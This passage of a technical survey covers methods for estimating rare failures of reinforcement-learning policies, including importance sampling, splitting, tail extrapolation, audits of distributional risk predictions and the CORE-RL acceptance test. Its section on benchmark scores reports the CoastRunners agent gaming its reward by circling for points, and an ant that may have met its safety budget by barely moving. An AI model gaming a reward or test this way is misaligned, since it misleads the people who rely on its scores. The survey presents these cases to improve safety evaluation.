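Running some of the episodes in ordinary conditions can still miss failures there. If the policy fails in 0.01% of episodes outside the hard conditions, and the tester draws 5,000 of 10,000 episodes at random from all conditions, there is a 61% chance that none of those 5,000 shows such a failure. Ruling out a 0.01% failure rate takes about 30,000 random episodes without a failure, and the tester was using importance sampling to avoid running that many. Importance sampling saves so many episodes only because the tester assumes that most conditions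 are safe.

Even if the tester knew about the extra failures, the method would save a much smaller share of episodes than in the original example. With the correct f, the square-root rule would assign only about 9% of episodes to the hard conditions, and the test would need 60% as many episodes as random testing for the same accuracy, compared with 1% in the original example. The method is most useful when failures are concentrated in a small part of the conditions and the tester knows which part.

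Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the usual error estimate may give no warning of this problem. In their example, a system fails if a single random disturbance X, which has a standard normal distribution, is too high or too low. Suppose that the system fails above 4 or below −3, but the tester knows only about the failures above 4 and samples from a normal distribution centred on 4. The estimate will settle at 0.003%, while the true failure rate is 0.138%, more than 40 times as high. Only about one in 800 billion samples would fall below −3, so in practice the tester would see consistent results and a small standard error.

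Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against millions of random episodes per policy. The two agreed, which suggests that their predictor did not miss any important failures. A developer with a new and very reliable policy usually cannot make this check.

### Policies that fail in several ways

Uesato and colleagues' method chooses only the starting condition, but many failures depend on what happens later in the episode. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, train a proposal, which is a rule for choosing a disturbance at every step according to the current state. If π(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in ordinary use and q(x | s) its density under the proposal, the importance weight of an episode is the product of the ratios at each step:

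W = ∏ₜ π(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ).

A product of hundreds of ratios can be extremely large or small, so a poor proposal soon makes the estimate useless. A proposal may also focus on one kind of failure and ignore the rest. Corso and colleagues therefore train several proposals, draw episodes from all of them, and calculate the weights from their average density. If one of M equally sampled proposals is the distribution of ordinary conditions, no weight can exceed M. This limits how much the estimate is distorted when the test includes a failure that the other proposals missed.

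Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, measured what happens when a proposal distribution misses some failures. One of their test systems was a pendulum-balancing controller that lets the pendulum fall, to the left or the right, about once in 51,000 episodes. They compared several methods in ten trials of 50,000 simulated episodes each. The cross-entropy method, a standard technique that repeatedly fits a distribution to the worst samples so far, found falls in only one direction. Its estimates of the failure probability were on average 54% too low, and they varied so little between trials that repeating the test would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

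Delecki and colleagues propose a method that trains a neural network on episodes that fail or nearly fail. On a system that can fall in either direction, the method found both kinds of fall, and its estimates of the failure probability were 4% too low on average. They also tested it on a car at a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision avoidance system and an F-16 ground collision avoidance system. Across the four systems, its average error ranged from 6% to 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for random testing. All four had failure rates of a few in 100,000, which is high enough to check the estimates with ten million random episodes.

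Arief and colleagues suggest estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They train a classifier that may label safe conditions as failures but never labels failures as safe, then estimate the probability of everything it labels as a failure. A poor classifier therefore makes the bound too high rather than too low. This is guaranteed only if, roughly, making a failing condition more extreme never makes it safe, and a neural network policy may not meet this condition.

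### Splitting

Splitting breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. If d is the smallest distance between a car and any obstacle during an episode, the probability of a collision is

P(d < 10 m) × P(d < 5 m | d < 10 m) × … × P(collision | d < 0.5 m).

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) describes how to estimate each factor. The tester runs N simulations and discards those that never come within 10 metres of an obstacle. The share that remains estimates the first factor. The tester then replaces each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen remaining run up to the moment it first came within 10 metres, and simulates the rest with new random events. Repeating the procedure with a threshold of 5 metres estimates the second factor, and so on.

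Suppose each of five stages has 1,000 runs, and a tenth of the runs pass each stage. The estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the stages were independent, the standard error would be about 21% of the estimate. Random testing would need 2.2 million episodes for the same accuracy. The actual error is larger because copies of the same run resemble each other.

Adaptive versions choose the thresholds during the test. According to *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), splitting can find quite different kinds of failure because it doesn't need a model of where the failures are. But it needs a simulator that can restart mid-episode and a score for how close each run came to failing. Uesato and colleagues did not use splitting because they recorded only whether the policy failed. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the handmade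 score with embeddings, the numerical representations that a neural network learns from data.

Splitting can miss failures if its score is misleading. For example, if the score is the distance to the nearest obstacle, splitting will discard a run on an empty road even if the camera is about to fail. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting, like importance sampling, can underestimate the failure rate without any visible sign.

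### Extrapolating from the worst results

All of these methods deliberately cause failures, which may be unacceptable outside a simulator. Extreme value theory instead uses the worst results of an ordinary test to estimate the probability of even worse ones. It requires a measure of severity, such as the cost of an episode. For most standard distributions, the amounts by which results exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

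P(C > u + y | C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ implies a maximum possible cost.

Suppose that a tester runs 10,000 episodes, that 100 of them cost more than 50, and that those 100 exceed 50 by an average of 10. The tester wants to know the probability of a cost above 120, which no episode has reached. The answer depends heavily on ξ:

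| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Estimated probability of a cost above 120 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 12 | 0 (the maximum cost is 110) |
| 0 | 10 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 1 in 16,000 |

All three rows have the same average excess. With only 100 results above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which may be too large to distinguish the three cases. A tester should therefore report the whole range of estimates, not just the best fit.

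The tester can check the tail fit by raising the threshold and seeing whether ξ stays about the same, or by fitting the tail to a small part of the data and seeing whether that fit predicts the worst results in the rest. Neither check gives much evidence about costs far beyond the largest in the data.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies a simple version of extrapolation that Erik Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. The tester gives each of M test tasks a risk score, which measures how close the policy came to failing, and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. The estimated probability of exceeding the i-th highest score is i/(M + 1). If the tail is exponential, the logarithms of these probabilities fall on a straight line when plotted against the scores. The tester fits a line to the highest scores, usually the top ten, and extends it to find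 the score that one task in n will exceed.

The forecast can be wrong for three reasons. With only ten points, the line is noisy and, under the usual formula, tends to forecast too high a score. The true tail may also be curved, and if it is heavier than exponential, the forecast will be too low. Finally, deployment may include a rare kind of task that the test lacks, and the line may not predict its scores at all.

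Missing a rare kind of task is the most serious of these problems, because no fitting method can solve it. If a test of policy A includes no disasters, the data contain no evidence that a return of −500 is possible. Schwarzer and Niekum also found large errors on real data when they used the method to forecast the highest probability that a language model would begin its reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

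### Training a policy to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum try to make forecasts more accurate by changing the policy instead of the forecasting method. At each step of further training, they randomly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that represents real use. They forecast the highest scores in the larger set from the test set, then adjust the policy to reduce the forecast's squared error.

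A policy could become more predictable by performing worse. In an experiment where a language model had to keep a password secret, training it only for an accurate forecast raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore use only the parts of each update that would lower a task's risk score, and they add a term to preserve ordinary performance.

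In their reinforcement learning experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping on traps. The risk score was expected regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's expected return. Only 0.15% of layouts contained traps, but those had many. A test set of 96 layouts had an 87% chance of containing no layouts with traps, while a set of 1,920 usually contained about three. The experiment was therefore designed so that the original policy's forecast would usually be too low.

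| Method | Reduction in squared forecast error | Reduction with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 6-fold |
| Further training for return | 15-fold | 26-fold |
| Training for an accurate forecast | 14-fold | 52-fold |

Calibration here means correcting the forecast with an adjustment fitted to the training tasks. Without calibration, training for an accurate forecast was no better than ordinary training for return. With calibration, squared error fell 52-fold, so the typical error fell about sevenfold. The policy's average return also rose by 27%, and its worst regret fell to less than a third of its original value. Both improvements were larger than those from ordinary training.

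These experiments used exact risk scores, which are rarely available. Schwarzer and Niekum also estimated each score from 1 to 16 sampled episodes, and the squared error still fell by a factor of 6.5 to 30. With 8 or 16 episodes per layout, their method clearly outperformed training for return, even without calibration.

The training tasks have to include the rare layouts, because the policy can't learn to make its scores on them predictable without encountering them. In the grid experiment, the designers knew about the traps and could generate as many layouts as they needed. A developer who doesn't know that a kind of failure exists can't deliberately generate training tasks that cause it, so the forecast may be just as wrong after training as before.

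## Whether a policy's own risk estimates can be trusted

The methods so far measure risk by running a policy and recording what happens. Some algorithms also learn to predict how much the return could vary after each action. If these predictions were accurate, a tester could use the network's output to estimate tail risk instead of running thousands of episodes, and a robot could use it to avoid dangerous moves. WCSAC gives one reason to doubt their accuracy, because it penalized its predicted CVaR in training but still far exceeded its cost budget.

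### Predicting a distribution of returns

DQN and similar algorithms predict one number for each action, the expected return. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of returns. If Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(S′, A′),

where R is the next reward, S′ and A′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Three algorithms represent this distribution in different ways:

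- C51, from Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, fixes 51 evenly spaced returns and learns the probability of each.
- QR-DQN, from Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, which are quantiles. To learn the 10% quantile, it raises its estimate by 0.1 of a step when the outcome is higher and lowers it by 0.9 of a step when the outcome is lower. The estimate settles where 10% of outcomes fall below it.
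- IQN, from Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, takes any probability level as an input and outputs the return at that level.

Averaging the predicted return quantiles over levels from 0 to α gives a predicted CVaR. A cautious policy can pick the action with the highest predicted CVaR, or hand over to a backup controller when the predicted spread is wide. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents such predictions as important for robotics and finance. Recent methods such as *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) still learn quantiles the way QR-DQN does.

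These algorithms became popular because they scored well. C51 averaged 701% of the human score on 57 Atari games, compared with 228% for DQN, but it chose actions by their predicted mean, so its scores are not evidence that the predicted tails are accurate. Cautious play with IQN is not clear evidence either. It raised the average score on two of six games, possibly just because staying alive longer earns more points, and the most cautious version did worse on two others.

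### Why the predictions may not match the world

The network usually learns from one reward plus its own prediction for the next state, rather than from complete returns. Bellemare and colleagues proved that when the policy is also changing, the predicted mean converges to the right value but the rest of the distribution may not. Picking the action with the highest prediction also favours predictions that are too high by chance. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) points out that this bias can affect whole regions of the distribution, not just its mean.

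A network can also only approximate a distribution. C51 needs the lowest and highest returns to be set in advance. On Atari these were −10 and 10, so a return of −500 would count as −10. QR-DQN with 51 quantiles has its lowest quantile at a level of about 1%, so a disaster with a probability of 0.5% may not appear in the estimated distribution.

Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, give an example with two states, one worth 2 points per step and the other −1, and a discount factor of 0.9. With only two quantiles, the algorithm puts half the probability on a return of 20, which would require staying in the better state forever. With 100 quantiles, the fit is very good. They also prove that the average error across quantiles is at most

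(V_max − V_min) / (2m(1 − γ)),

where m is the number of quantiles and V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. In this example, with m = 100, the limit is 1.5. But if all of that error fell in the worst 5% of outcomes, the predicted CVaR could be wrong by 30, which is the whole range of possible returns. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about the tail.

Common implementations add a further approximation by smoothing the quantile loss to make training more stable and raise the return. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that only the unsmoothed loss estimates exact quantiles.

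A wide predicted distribution can mean that the outcome is random, or that the network has seen too little data to predict it. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a small grid with a cliff to show the effect of confusing the two. A route along the edge had an expected return of 4.8 but a risk of falling, while a safe route always returned 4. Two cautious agents both learned to take the safe route. One treated all predicted spread as risk. The other counted only the spread on which two separately trained networks agreed, and it learned the route faster and fell less often while learning.

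### Checking predictions against restarted simulations

In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (July 2026), Prasad tested whether these problems matter for decisions. The audit covered 33 training runs of QR-DQN, C51 and IQN on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

It looks for states where the network predicts a risk trade-off between the two actions with the highest predicted means. The size of the predicted trade-off is

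Δ = W₁ − |μ₁ − μ₂|,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the predicted means and W₁ is the average distance between the two distributions' quantiles. If one action is at least as good at every quantile, Δ is zero, and a cautious user and a risk-neutral one would agree on the choice. If the two actions had the returns of policies A and B from earlier, W₁ would be 10.98 and the difference in means 0.9, so Δ would be about 10.1.

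For each run, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by predicted Δ and selected 49 from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. Prasad then restarted the simulator 2,000 times from each selected state for each of the two actions, forcing the action and then letting the policy play on. A trade-off counted as confirmed if the measured Δ was larger than chance would produce, and as refuted if the predicted Δ was implausibly large given the measured returns. Both tests allowed for the many comparisons.

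| Algorithm | Runs | Breakout: refuted in top 2% (rest) | Seaquest: refuted in top 2% (rest) | Asterix: refuted in top 2% (rest) | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 15 | 84% (20%) | 84% (15%) | 66% (5%) | 0 of 735 |
| C51 | 9 | 81% (10%) | 95% (16%) | 57% (5%) | 0 of 441 |
| IQN | 9 | 64% (7%) | 79% (7%) | 40% (8%) | 0 of 441 |

Small predictions are hard to refute, so the low refutation rates outside the top 2% do not show that those predictions were more accurate. To control for prediction size, Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN network's predictions among its audited states and repeated the tests. The refutation rate in the top 2% was 79% before shuffling and 81% after, so the networks were no better than chance at matching their largest predicted trade-offs to the right states.

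Prasad argues that most of the refuted trade-offs did not exist, rather than being real but exaggerated, because the audit could typically detect any trade-off larger than about 0.07 and confirmed none. The clearest cases were Breakout states where the ball was already lost. All 2,000 restarts gave the same return, but the network predicted trade-offs as large as 0.44.

Across the 33 runs, score and refutation rate were uncorrelated, so better players did not predict more accurately. The false trade-offs also differed between seeds, which suggests they came from training rather than from the games.

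Acting on the predictions had mixed results. Prasad took highly ranked states where one action truly had a better CVaR at α = 0.1 and checked how often choosing by predicted CVaR or by predicted mean led to that action. For QR-DQN on Breakout, predicted CVaR led to the safer action 81% of the time and predicted mean 44%. On Seaquest, predicted CVaR did worse than chance, at 34%, compared with 63% for the mean. On Asterix, both were close to 50%. These percentages come from only 27 to 35 states per game, but C51's risk estimates did worse than its means on all three games. Prasad found no way to tell in advance when using the risk estimates would help.

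### Two errors that produced wrong audits

Prasad's first two attempts at the audit gave convincing but false results. In the first, copying the simulator's state also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future. Real outcomes appeared to have no randomness, and every predicted risk therefore counted as false in the audit. Prasad noticed only because a game with randomly appearing objects was behaving predictably. Giving each copy a new seed fixes the problem.

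The second audit made the opposite mistake. It used a fixed threshold of 0.05 for the measured Δ and "confirmed" two thirds of the predicted trade-offs, all of which were noise. Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so the measured Δ is above zero even when the true value is zero. With 200 restarts on one highly variable Breakout state, this noise averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 in 5% of cases. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of restarts, so using 2,000 cuts it by about two thirds. The final audit also measured the noise separately for each state, by comparing two halves of the returns from a single action.

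### A test with known risks

An audit may confirm nothing because it cannot detect real risk. Prasad therefore built RiskyGrid, a corridor of ten steps. At each step the agent either takes a certain 0.5 points or flips a fair coin for 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g, where g is visible and varies from 0 to 2. Both actions have the same mean, so every step with g above zero is a real trade-off.

The audit confirmed 143 of QR-DQN's 147 trade-offs, and the other four were steps with g = 0, where there was no trade-off to confirm. The predicted and measured sizes had a correlation of 0.92. In a version with much smaller gambles, the audit still confirmed 96% to 100% of the real trade-offs at every size, down to g = 0.05.

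The algorithm can therefore learn real risks, at least when they are visible and take effect immediately. RiskyGrid does not test faint risks that emerge over many steps, and Prasad acknowledges having no ground truth for those.

Three repairs did not solve the problem on MinAtar. After risk-averse training, the audit refuted 88% to 98% of the top predictions and confirmed none. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduced refutations from 95% to 57% on Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% on Seaquest. It produced just eight confirmations, all on Breakout. Recalibration, which rescales predictions to fit measured outcomes, worked on RiskyGrid. On MinAtar, it reduced refutations only by shrinking the top predictions so far that the network no longer predicted any real trade-off.

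The audit is one study of small games that seem to contain few real trade-offs, so it is much better evidence of false alarms than of missed dangers. It also compares two actions and ignores errors that affect both equally, so a network could fail it and still identify a state that is dangerous whatever the agent does. Prasad also audited pretrained agents on two full Atari games and found similar results on Breakout, but those agents had trained without the randomness used in the test, so this was not an independent replication.

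### Evidence that learned estimates can help

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, found learned risk estimates useful for a simulated truck crossing an intersection with a blocked view. With light traffic, an IQN policy trained on the mean collided in 10.8% of episodes. Training on CVaR at α = 0.5 reduced this to 0.1% but raised the average crossing time from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

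In heavier traffic, the researchers kept the policy trained on the mean and made the truck stop before the intersection, if it still could, whenever the predicted variance exceeded a threshold. A truck that stops more often will probably collide less even if it stops at random, so the added crossing time matters too. With a moderate threshold, collisions fell from 1.7% to 0.5% while the average crossing time rose only from 33.0 to 34.7 seconds, which suggests that the predicted variance was high at dangerous moments. The strictest threshold eliminated collisions in the test but nearly doubled the crossing time. Each test had 1,000 episodes per policy, so even a policy with no collisions could have a true collision rate of up to 0.3%.

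Hoel and colleagues also trained ensembles of networks and used disagreement between them to detect unfamiliar situations. Without this check, collisions rose sharply when other cars drove faster than any in training. A strict version of the check kept collisions near zero, although more trucks failed to cross in time.

These results are compatible with Prasad's. The intersection has a large, frequent risk that depends strongly on the truck's action, so it may resemble RiskyGrid more than MinAtar. Hoel and colleagues also ran a different test, measuring whether acting on the estimates prevented collisions rather than whether the predicted distributions were correct.

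They warn against training a policy on the mean and then switching to CVaR when it is in use. The predicted returns are calculated as if later decisions will also follow the mean, which is no longer true after the switch. In their small example, a properly retrained cautious policy always earns 1, while switching without retraining always earns 0.

### Calibration and conformal corrections

A predicted tail is calibrated if outcomes fall in it as often as predicted. To check a predicted 5% quantile, a tester can count how many returns fall below it. In 1,000 independent episodes, the count should be about 50, and any count from 37 to 63 is consistent with a correct prediction. This checks the predicted VaR but not the CVaR, so the tester should also compare the average return in the tail with the predicted CVaR.

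Calibration on average is not enough for making decisions. Suppose a robot fails 10% of the time in half of all states and never in the others. A network that predicts a 5% risk everywhere is perfectly calibrated overall, but it cannot help the robot avoid the dangerous states.

Conformal prediction corrects a model's intervals using data that the model did not train on. In the simplest version, the tester measures how far each return in that data was from the model's predicted mean, then finds the distance q that 90% of the returns fall within. The interval for a new case is its predicted mean plus or minus q. If the new case comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, the interval will contain its return about 90% of the time, even if the model is poor.

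Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, adapted this to tasks that continue indefinitely, where nobody observes the complete return. They add up a few observed rewards and fill in the rest with a sample from the learned distribution. They also reweight the data when the policy under evaluation differs from the one that collected it. On two small simulated problems, intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles contained the return less often than the intended 90%. The corrected intervals came close to 90% on those problems and on Mountain Car.

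The correction still relies partly on the learned distribution, so its guarantee weakens if that distribution is poor. The guarantee also holds only on average over states. In the version that Gan and colleagues tested, the interval has the same width in every state, so it cannot show which states are riskier, even if the overall error rate is accurate. They note that more sophisticated versions are possible. Like VaR, a 90% interval does not show how bad the remaining 10% of outcomes can be.

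### Testing a risk estimate

An evaluator should test a policy's own risk estimates against outcomes. Testing is most useful in states where the estimate would change the decision. The evaluator should restart the simulator from those states with fresh random seeds and compare the results with a measured noise level. The test should also include some states with known risks, to check that it can detect them. If the estimate will trigger a backup controller, the evaluator should also compare this with triggering the backup equally often at random.

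Auditing a policy this way is cheap in a fast simulator. Prasad's entire study used 9.6 million restarts and cost less than $9 in computing. On a real robot, auditing one policy the same way would take 196,000 restarts, or 136 days at one minute each, even if someone could return the robot to exactly the same state every time. Without a simulator that can restart, the evaluator can still check calibration on ordinary test episodes, but that is a weaker test of whether the estimate will lead to safer choices.

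## From benchmark score to acceptance test

A buyer needs to know whether a policy will work in the buyer's own conditions. Benchmark scores are weak evidence of this, and adding test episodes does not fix the problem. In an acceptance test, the buyer instead defines failure, chooses the test conditions, sets a limit on the failure rate, and rejects any policy that has not been shown to stay below it.

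### Why a good score may not carry over

The reward may leave out something the user needs. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. Measuring the tail of the score would not have revealed the problem, because a boat that keeps circling can score well even in its worst episodes.

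DeepMind (2020) traces the problem to the extra rewards that designers add to make a task easier to learn. These can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns a value Φ(s) to each state and gives the agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, these rewards sum to zero around any closed loop, so circling gains the agent no extra reward, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave reward again on every lap.

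Episode limits can also hide failures. Patterson and colleagues note that in Mountain Car without a limit, a typical agent ran for a few thousand steps in its first episode. With a limit of 200 steps, an agent that would have reached the goal at step 3,000 gets the same score as one that would never have reached it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) distinguishes limits that belong to the task from limits that only make training more convenient. If a robot has ten minutes to clear a shelf, the limit is part of the task. If a robot has to stay upright all day, a 1,000-step limit in a simulator is only a convenience, and staying upright for those steps is little evidence about step 50,000.

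A time limit can also make a system look worse. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on long computer tasks, 79% of unresolved runs were still in progress when they reached the 90-minute limit.

Episodes that end early can make a policy look safer than it is. In one experiment by GS and colleagues, a simulated ant had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Adding noise to its sensors cut the share of episodes over the safety budget from 97.5% to zero. But the share in which it failed the task rose from 16% to 86%, so the ant may have stayed within the budget because it stopped early or barely moved.

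Test conditions are usually cleaner than real ones. GS and colleagues trained a policy with TRPO-Lagrangian and tested it on the navigation task PointGoal. It failed in 2.9% of episodes with perfect sensors and in 38.9% when they added random noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range.

Published results may also come from the best checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training. In the DQN runs described earlier, the return over the last 20 evaluations had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points. If these fluctuations are independent and roughly normal, the best of 20 evaluations will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average, which is 9 to 39 points in these runs. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a new test, just as the best seed does.

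Finally, conditions may change after release. Gazi and colleagues cite Gran Turismo, a realistic racing simulator, as a case where conditions hardly change. A policy trained entirely in simulation beat champion human players without further learning, partly because the rules and physics stayed the same from race to race. Conditions in a warehouse are less stable, and small changes can matter. When GS and colleagues made "mild" changes to the layout of a simulated driving task, a PPO policy still completed the task in every episode, but the share of episodes over the safety budget rose from 20% to 91%.

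### CORE-RL: testing a policy from the outside

CORE-RL, GS and colleagues' acceptance test from October 2026, is for buyers who can send observations to a policy and receive actions but cannot inspect its network, reward or training. It works as follows:

1. The buyer defines the goal, a cost budget d and the highest acceptable failure probability. An episode fails if it misses the goal or its cost exceeds d.
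2. The buyer runs the policy without added noise and rejects it if it fails too often.
3. The buyer adds noise to the policy's observations and actions. Each combination of a sensing-noise level and an action-noise level is one cell of a grid.
4. In each cell, the buyer counts failures and calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure probability.
5. The cells whose bounds are within the limit form the policy's operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which it has been tested.

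GS and colleagues trained one policy with each of four algorithms on each of three simulated tasks. They used 10,000 episodes per policy, a failure limit of 5% and a cost budget of 100. Only two of the twelve policies passed without added noise. The table shows six of them.

| Task | Algorithm | Missed goal | Over budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
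| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Car | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| PointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Fail |
| PointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

The combined definition of failure matters most for the TRPO-Lagrangian car. The car would have passed a test of either condition alone, but the two kinds of failure rarely occurred in the same episode, so together they exceeded the limit.

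The result also depends heavily on the cost budget. The Lagrangian algorithms trained with a limit of 25 on mean cost, but the acceptance test allowed 100 per episode. On PointGoal with mild noise, the average upper bound for the TRPO-Lagrangian policy was 3.3% with a budget of 100, 20% with a budget of 50 and 47% with a budget of 25. A buyer who needed each episode to stay within the training limit would have had to reject the policy.

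CORE-RL also gives a lower bound on the mean return, but in these experiments it was of little use. The PointGoal policy had a mean return of 21.7 and a lower bound of −278. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts

(b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

from the observed mean, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible returns, N is the number of episodes and δ is the allowed chance of error. The published figures imply an assumed range of 20,000, so the formula subtracts 300 points even with 10,000 episodes. A narrower range would give a more useful bound, but the buyer would have to justify it.

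### Testing many conditions at once

Some of the closest decisions came from tests that delayed the car's actions by a few time steps. These are the results for the TRPO-Lagrangian policy without added noise:

| Delay (steps) | Observed failure rate | Upper bound | Result at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60% | 5.13% | Fail |
| 1 | 4.12% | 4.62% | Pass |
| 2 | 4.14% | 4.64% | Pass |
| 5 | 4.20% | 4.70% | Pass |

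An observed rate of 4.60% is below the limit, but 10,000 episodes are not enough to show that the true rate is.

Oddly, the policy passed with a delay and failed without one. The difference between 4.12% and 4.60% could be chance, but the pattern across all the delay tests is probably real. A five-step delay also reduced the mean return from 23.4 to 18.6, so the car may have met fewer hazards because it completed less of its task. Limiting the operational design domain to the conditions that passed would be a poor basis for a release, because it would exclude normal operation.

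The bounds in the table are higher than they would be for a single test because they are corrected for testing 12 cells. If each cell independently had a 10% chance of a wrong bound, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 72%. GS and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 10% equally among the cells. Each bound then has 99.2% confidence, and the chance that any of the 12 is wrong is at most 10%.

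Correcting for the number of cells makes the decision about one cell depend on how many others the buyer tests. For 460 failures in 10,000 episodes, the upper bound is about 4.88% with no correction, 5.10% with 9 cells, 5.13% with 12 and 5.14% with 15. Under a 5% limit, the cell would therefore pass if tested alone but fail in a grid of any of these sizes.

The correction also covers only one grid at a time. GS and colleagues tested the car policy in 75 cells across seven kinds of disturbance. A correction covering all 75 cells would raise the bound for an observed 4.12% to about 4.75%, which still passes, but it would change an observed 4.43% from a pass to a fail.

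A buyer can avoid the multiple-testing correction by specifying the whole operational design domain before the test and accepting the policy only if every cell passes. If any cell has a true failure rate above 5%, it has at most a 10% chance of passing, so the policy has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly accepted. The correction is necessary when the buyer selects the passing cells after the test, as CORE-RL does.

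Near the limit, whether a policy passes or fails depends partly on chance. In three sets of 10,000 episodes with no disturbance, the car policy failed 4.59%, 4.60% and 4.81% of the time. To save effort, GS and colleagues suggest starting with fewer episodes and adding more only if the early results look promising. A buyer who does this should use a sequential test instead of the Clopper–Pearson bound.

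### Whether injected noise resembles real disturbances

A certificate for "5% sensor noise" is useful only if real sensor errors resemble the noise it covers. Random errors partly cancel out over many steps, but a badly calibrated sensor is wrong in the same direction all day, and a dirty camera may lose the same part of every image. A policy that performs well under random noise could therefore perform badly under these persistent errors.

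The noise levels are also hard to compare. GS and colleagues included bounded noise that they describe as adversarial, meaning that it is intended to make the policy fail. At its highest level, 0.06, the PointGoal policy failed in only about 3% of episodes, compared with 39% under ordinary random sensor noise at 0.05. The two levels may be on different scales, but noise that causes so few failures is not a convincing worst case.

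Some disturbances change the car or the layout rather than adding noise. Changing the car's mass and friction by 25% left the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rate between 4.6% and 5.3%. Mild changes to the layout raised it to 18.9%, but changes labelled "hard" raised it to only 15.8%, so it was hard to guess in advance even which changes would cause more failures.

A grid also leaves gaps between the conditions it tests. The PointGoal policy passed without sensor noise and failed badly at 5%, so its safe region ends somewhere between those levels, but the grid doesn't show where. A buyer could learn more by recording errors from the actual sensors, replaying them in the simulator and testing closely spaced noise levels around those that occur in use. GS and colleagues have not yet tried CORE-RL on a deployed system.

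### Hazard analysis

CORE-RL measures how often a policy fails, but the buyer must first decide what counts as failure and which conditions to vary. Hazard analysis is a systematic way to do this. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed for conventional engineered systems. STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, not just of broken parts, so it can identify hazards even when every component works.

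Their example is a small simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The analysis has five steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The losses are injury, property damage, damage to the drone and a failed delivery. One hazard is coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle.
2. Divide the mission into phases. Ordinary STPA draws a diagram of the system's controllers, but a neural network has no separate parts to draw. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead use takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.
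3. Ask how an action could cause a hazard in each phase. The drone might not avoid an obstacle, might swerve when there is none, might react too late or might not turn far enough.
4. Test each phase under disturbances such as wind, and examine the flight paths to find out why the unsafe actions happen.
5. Turn the findings into operating limits and changes to training.

Senczyszyn and colleagues tested a drone's obstacle avoidance, with 20 episodes per condition. The drone succeeded every time in winds of up to 2.25 metres per second, 95% of the time at 4.5, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With no wind and a cluster of three trees instead of a single tree, it succeeded 90% of the time.

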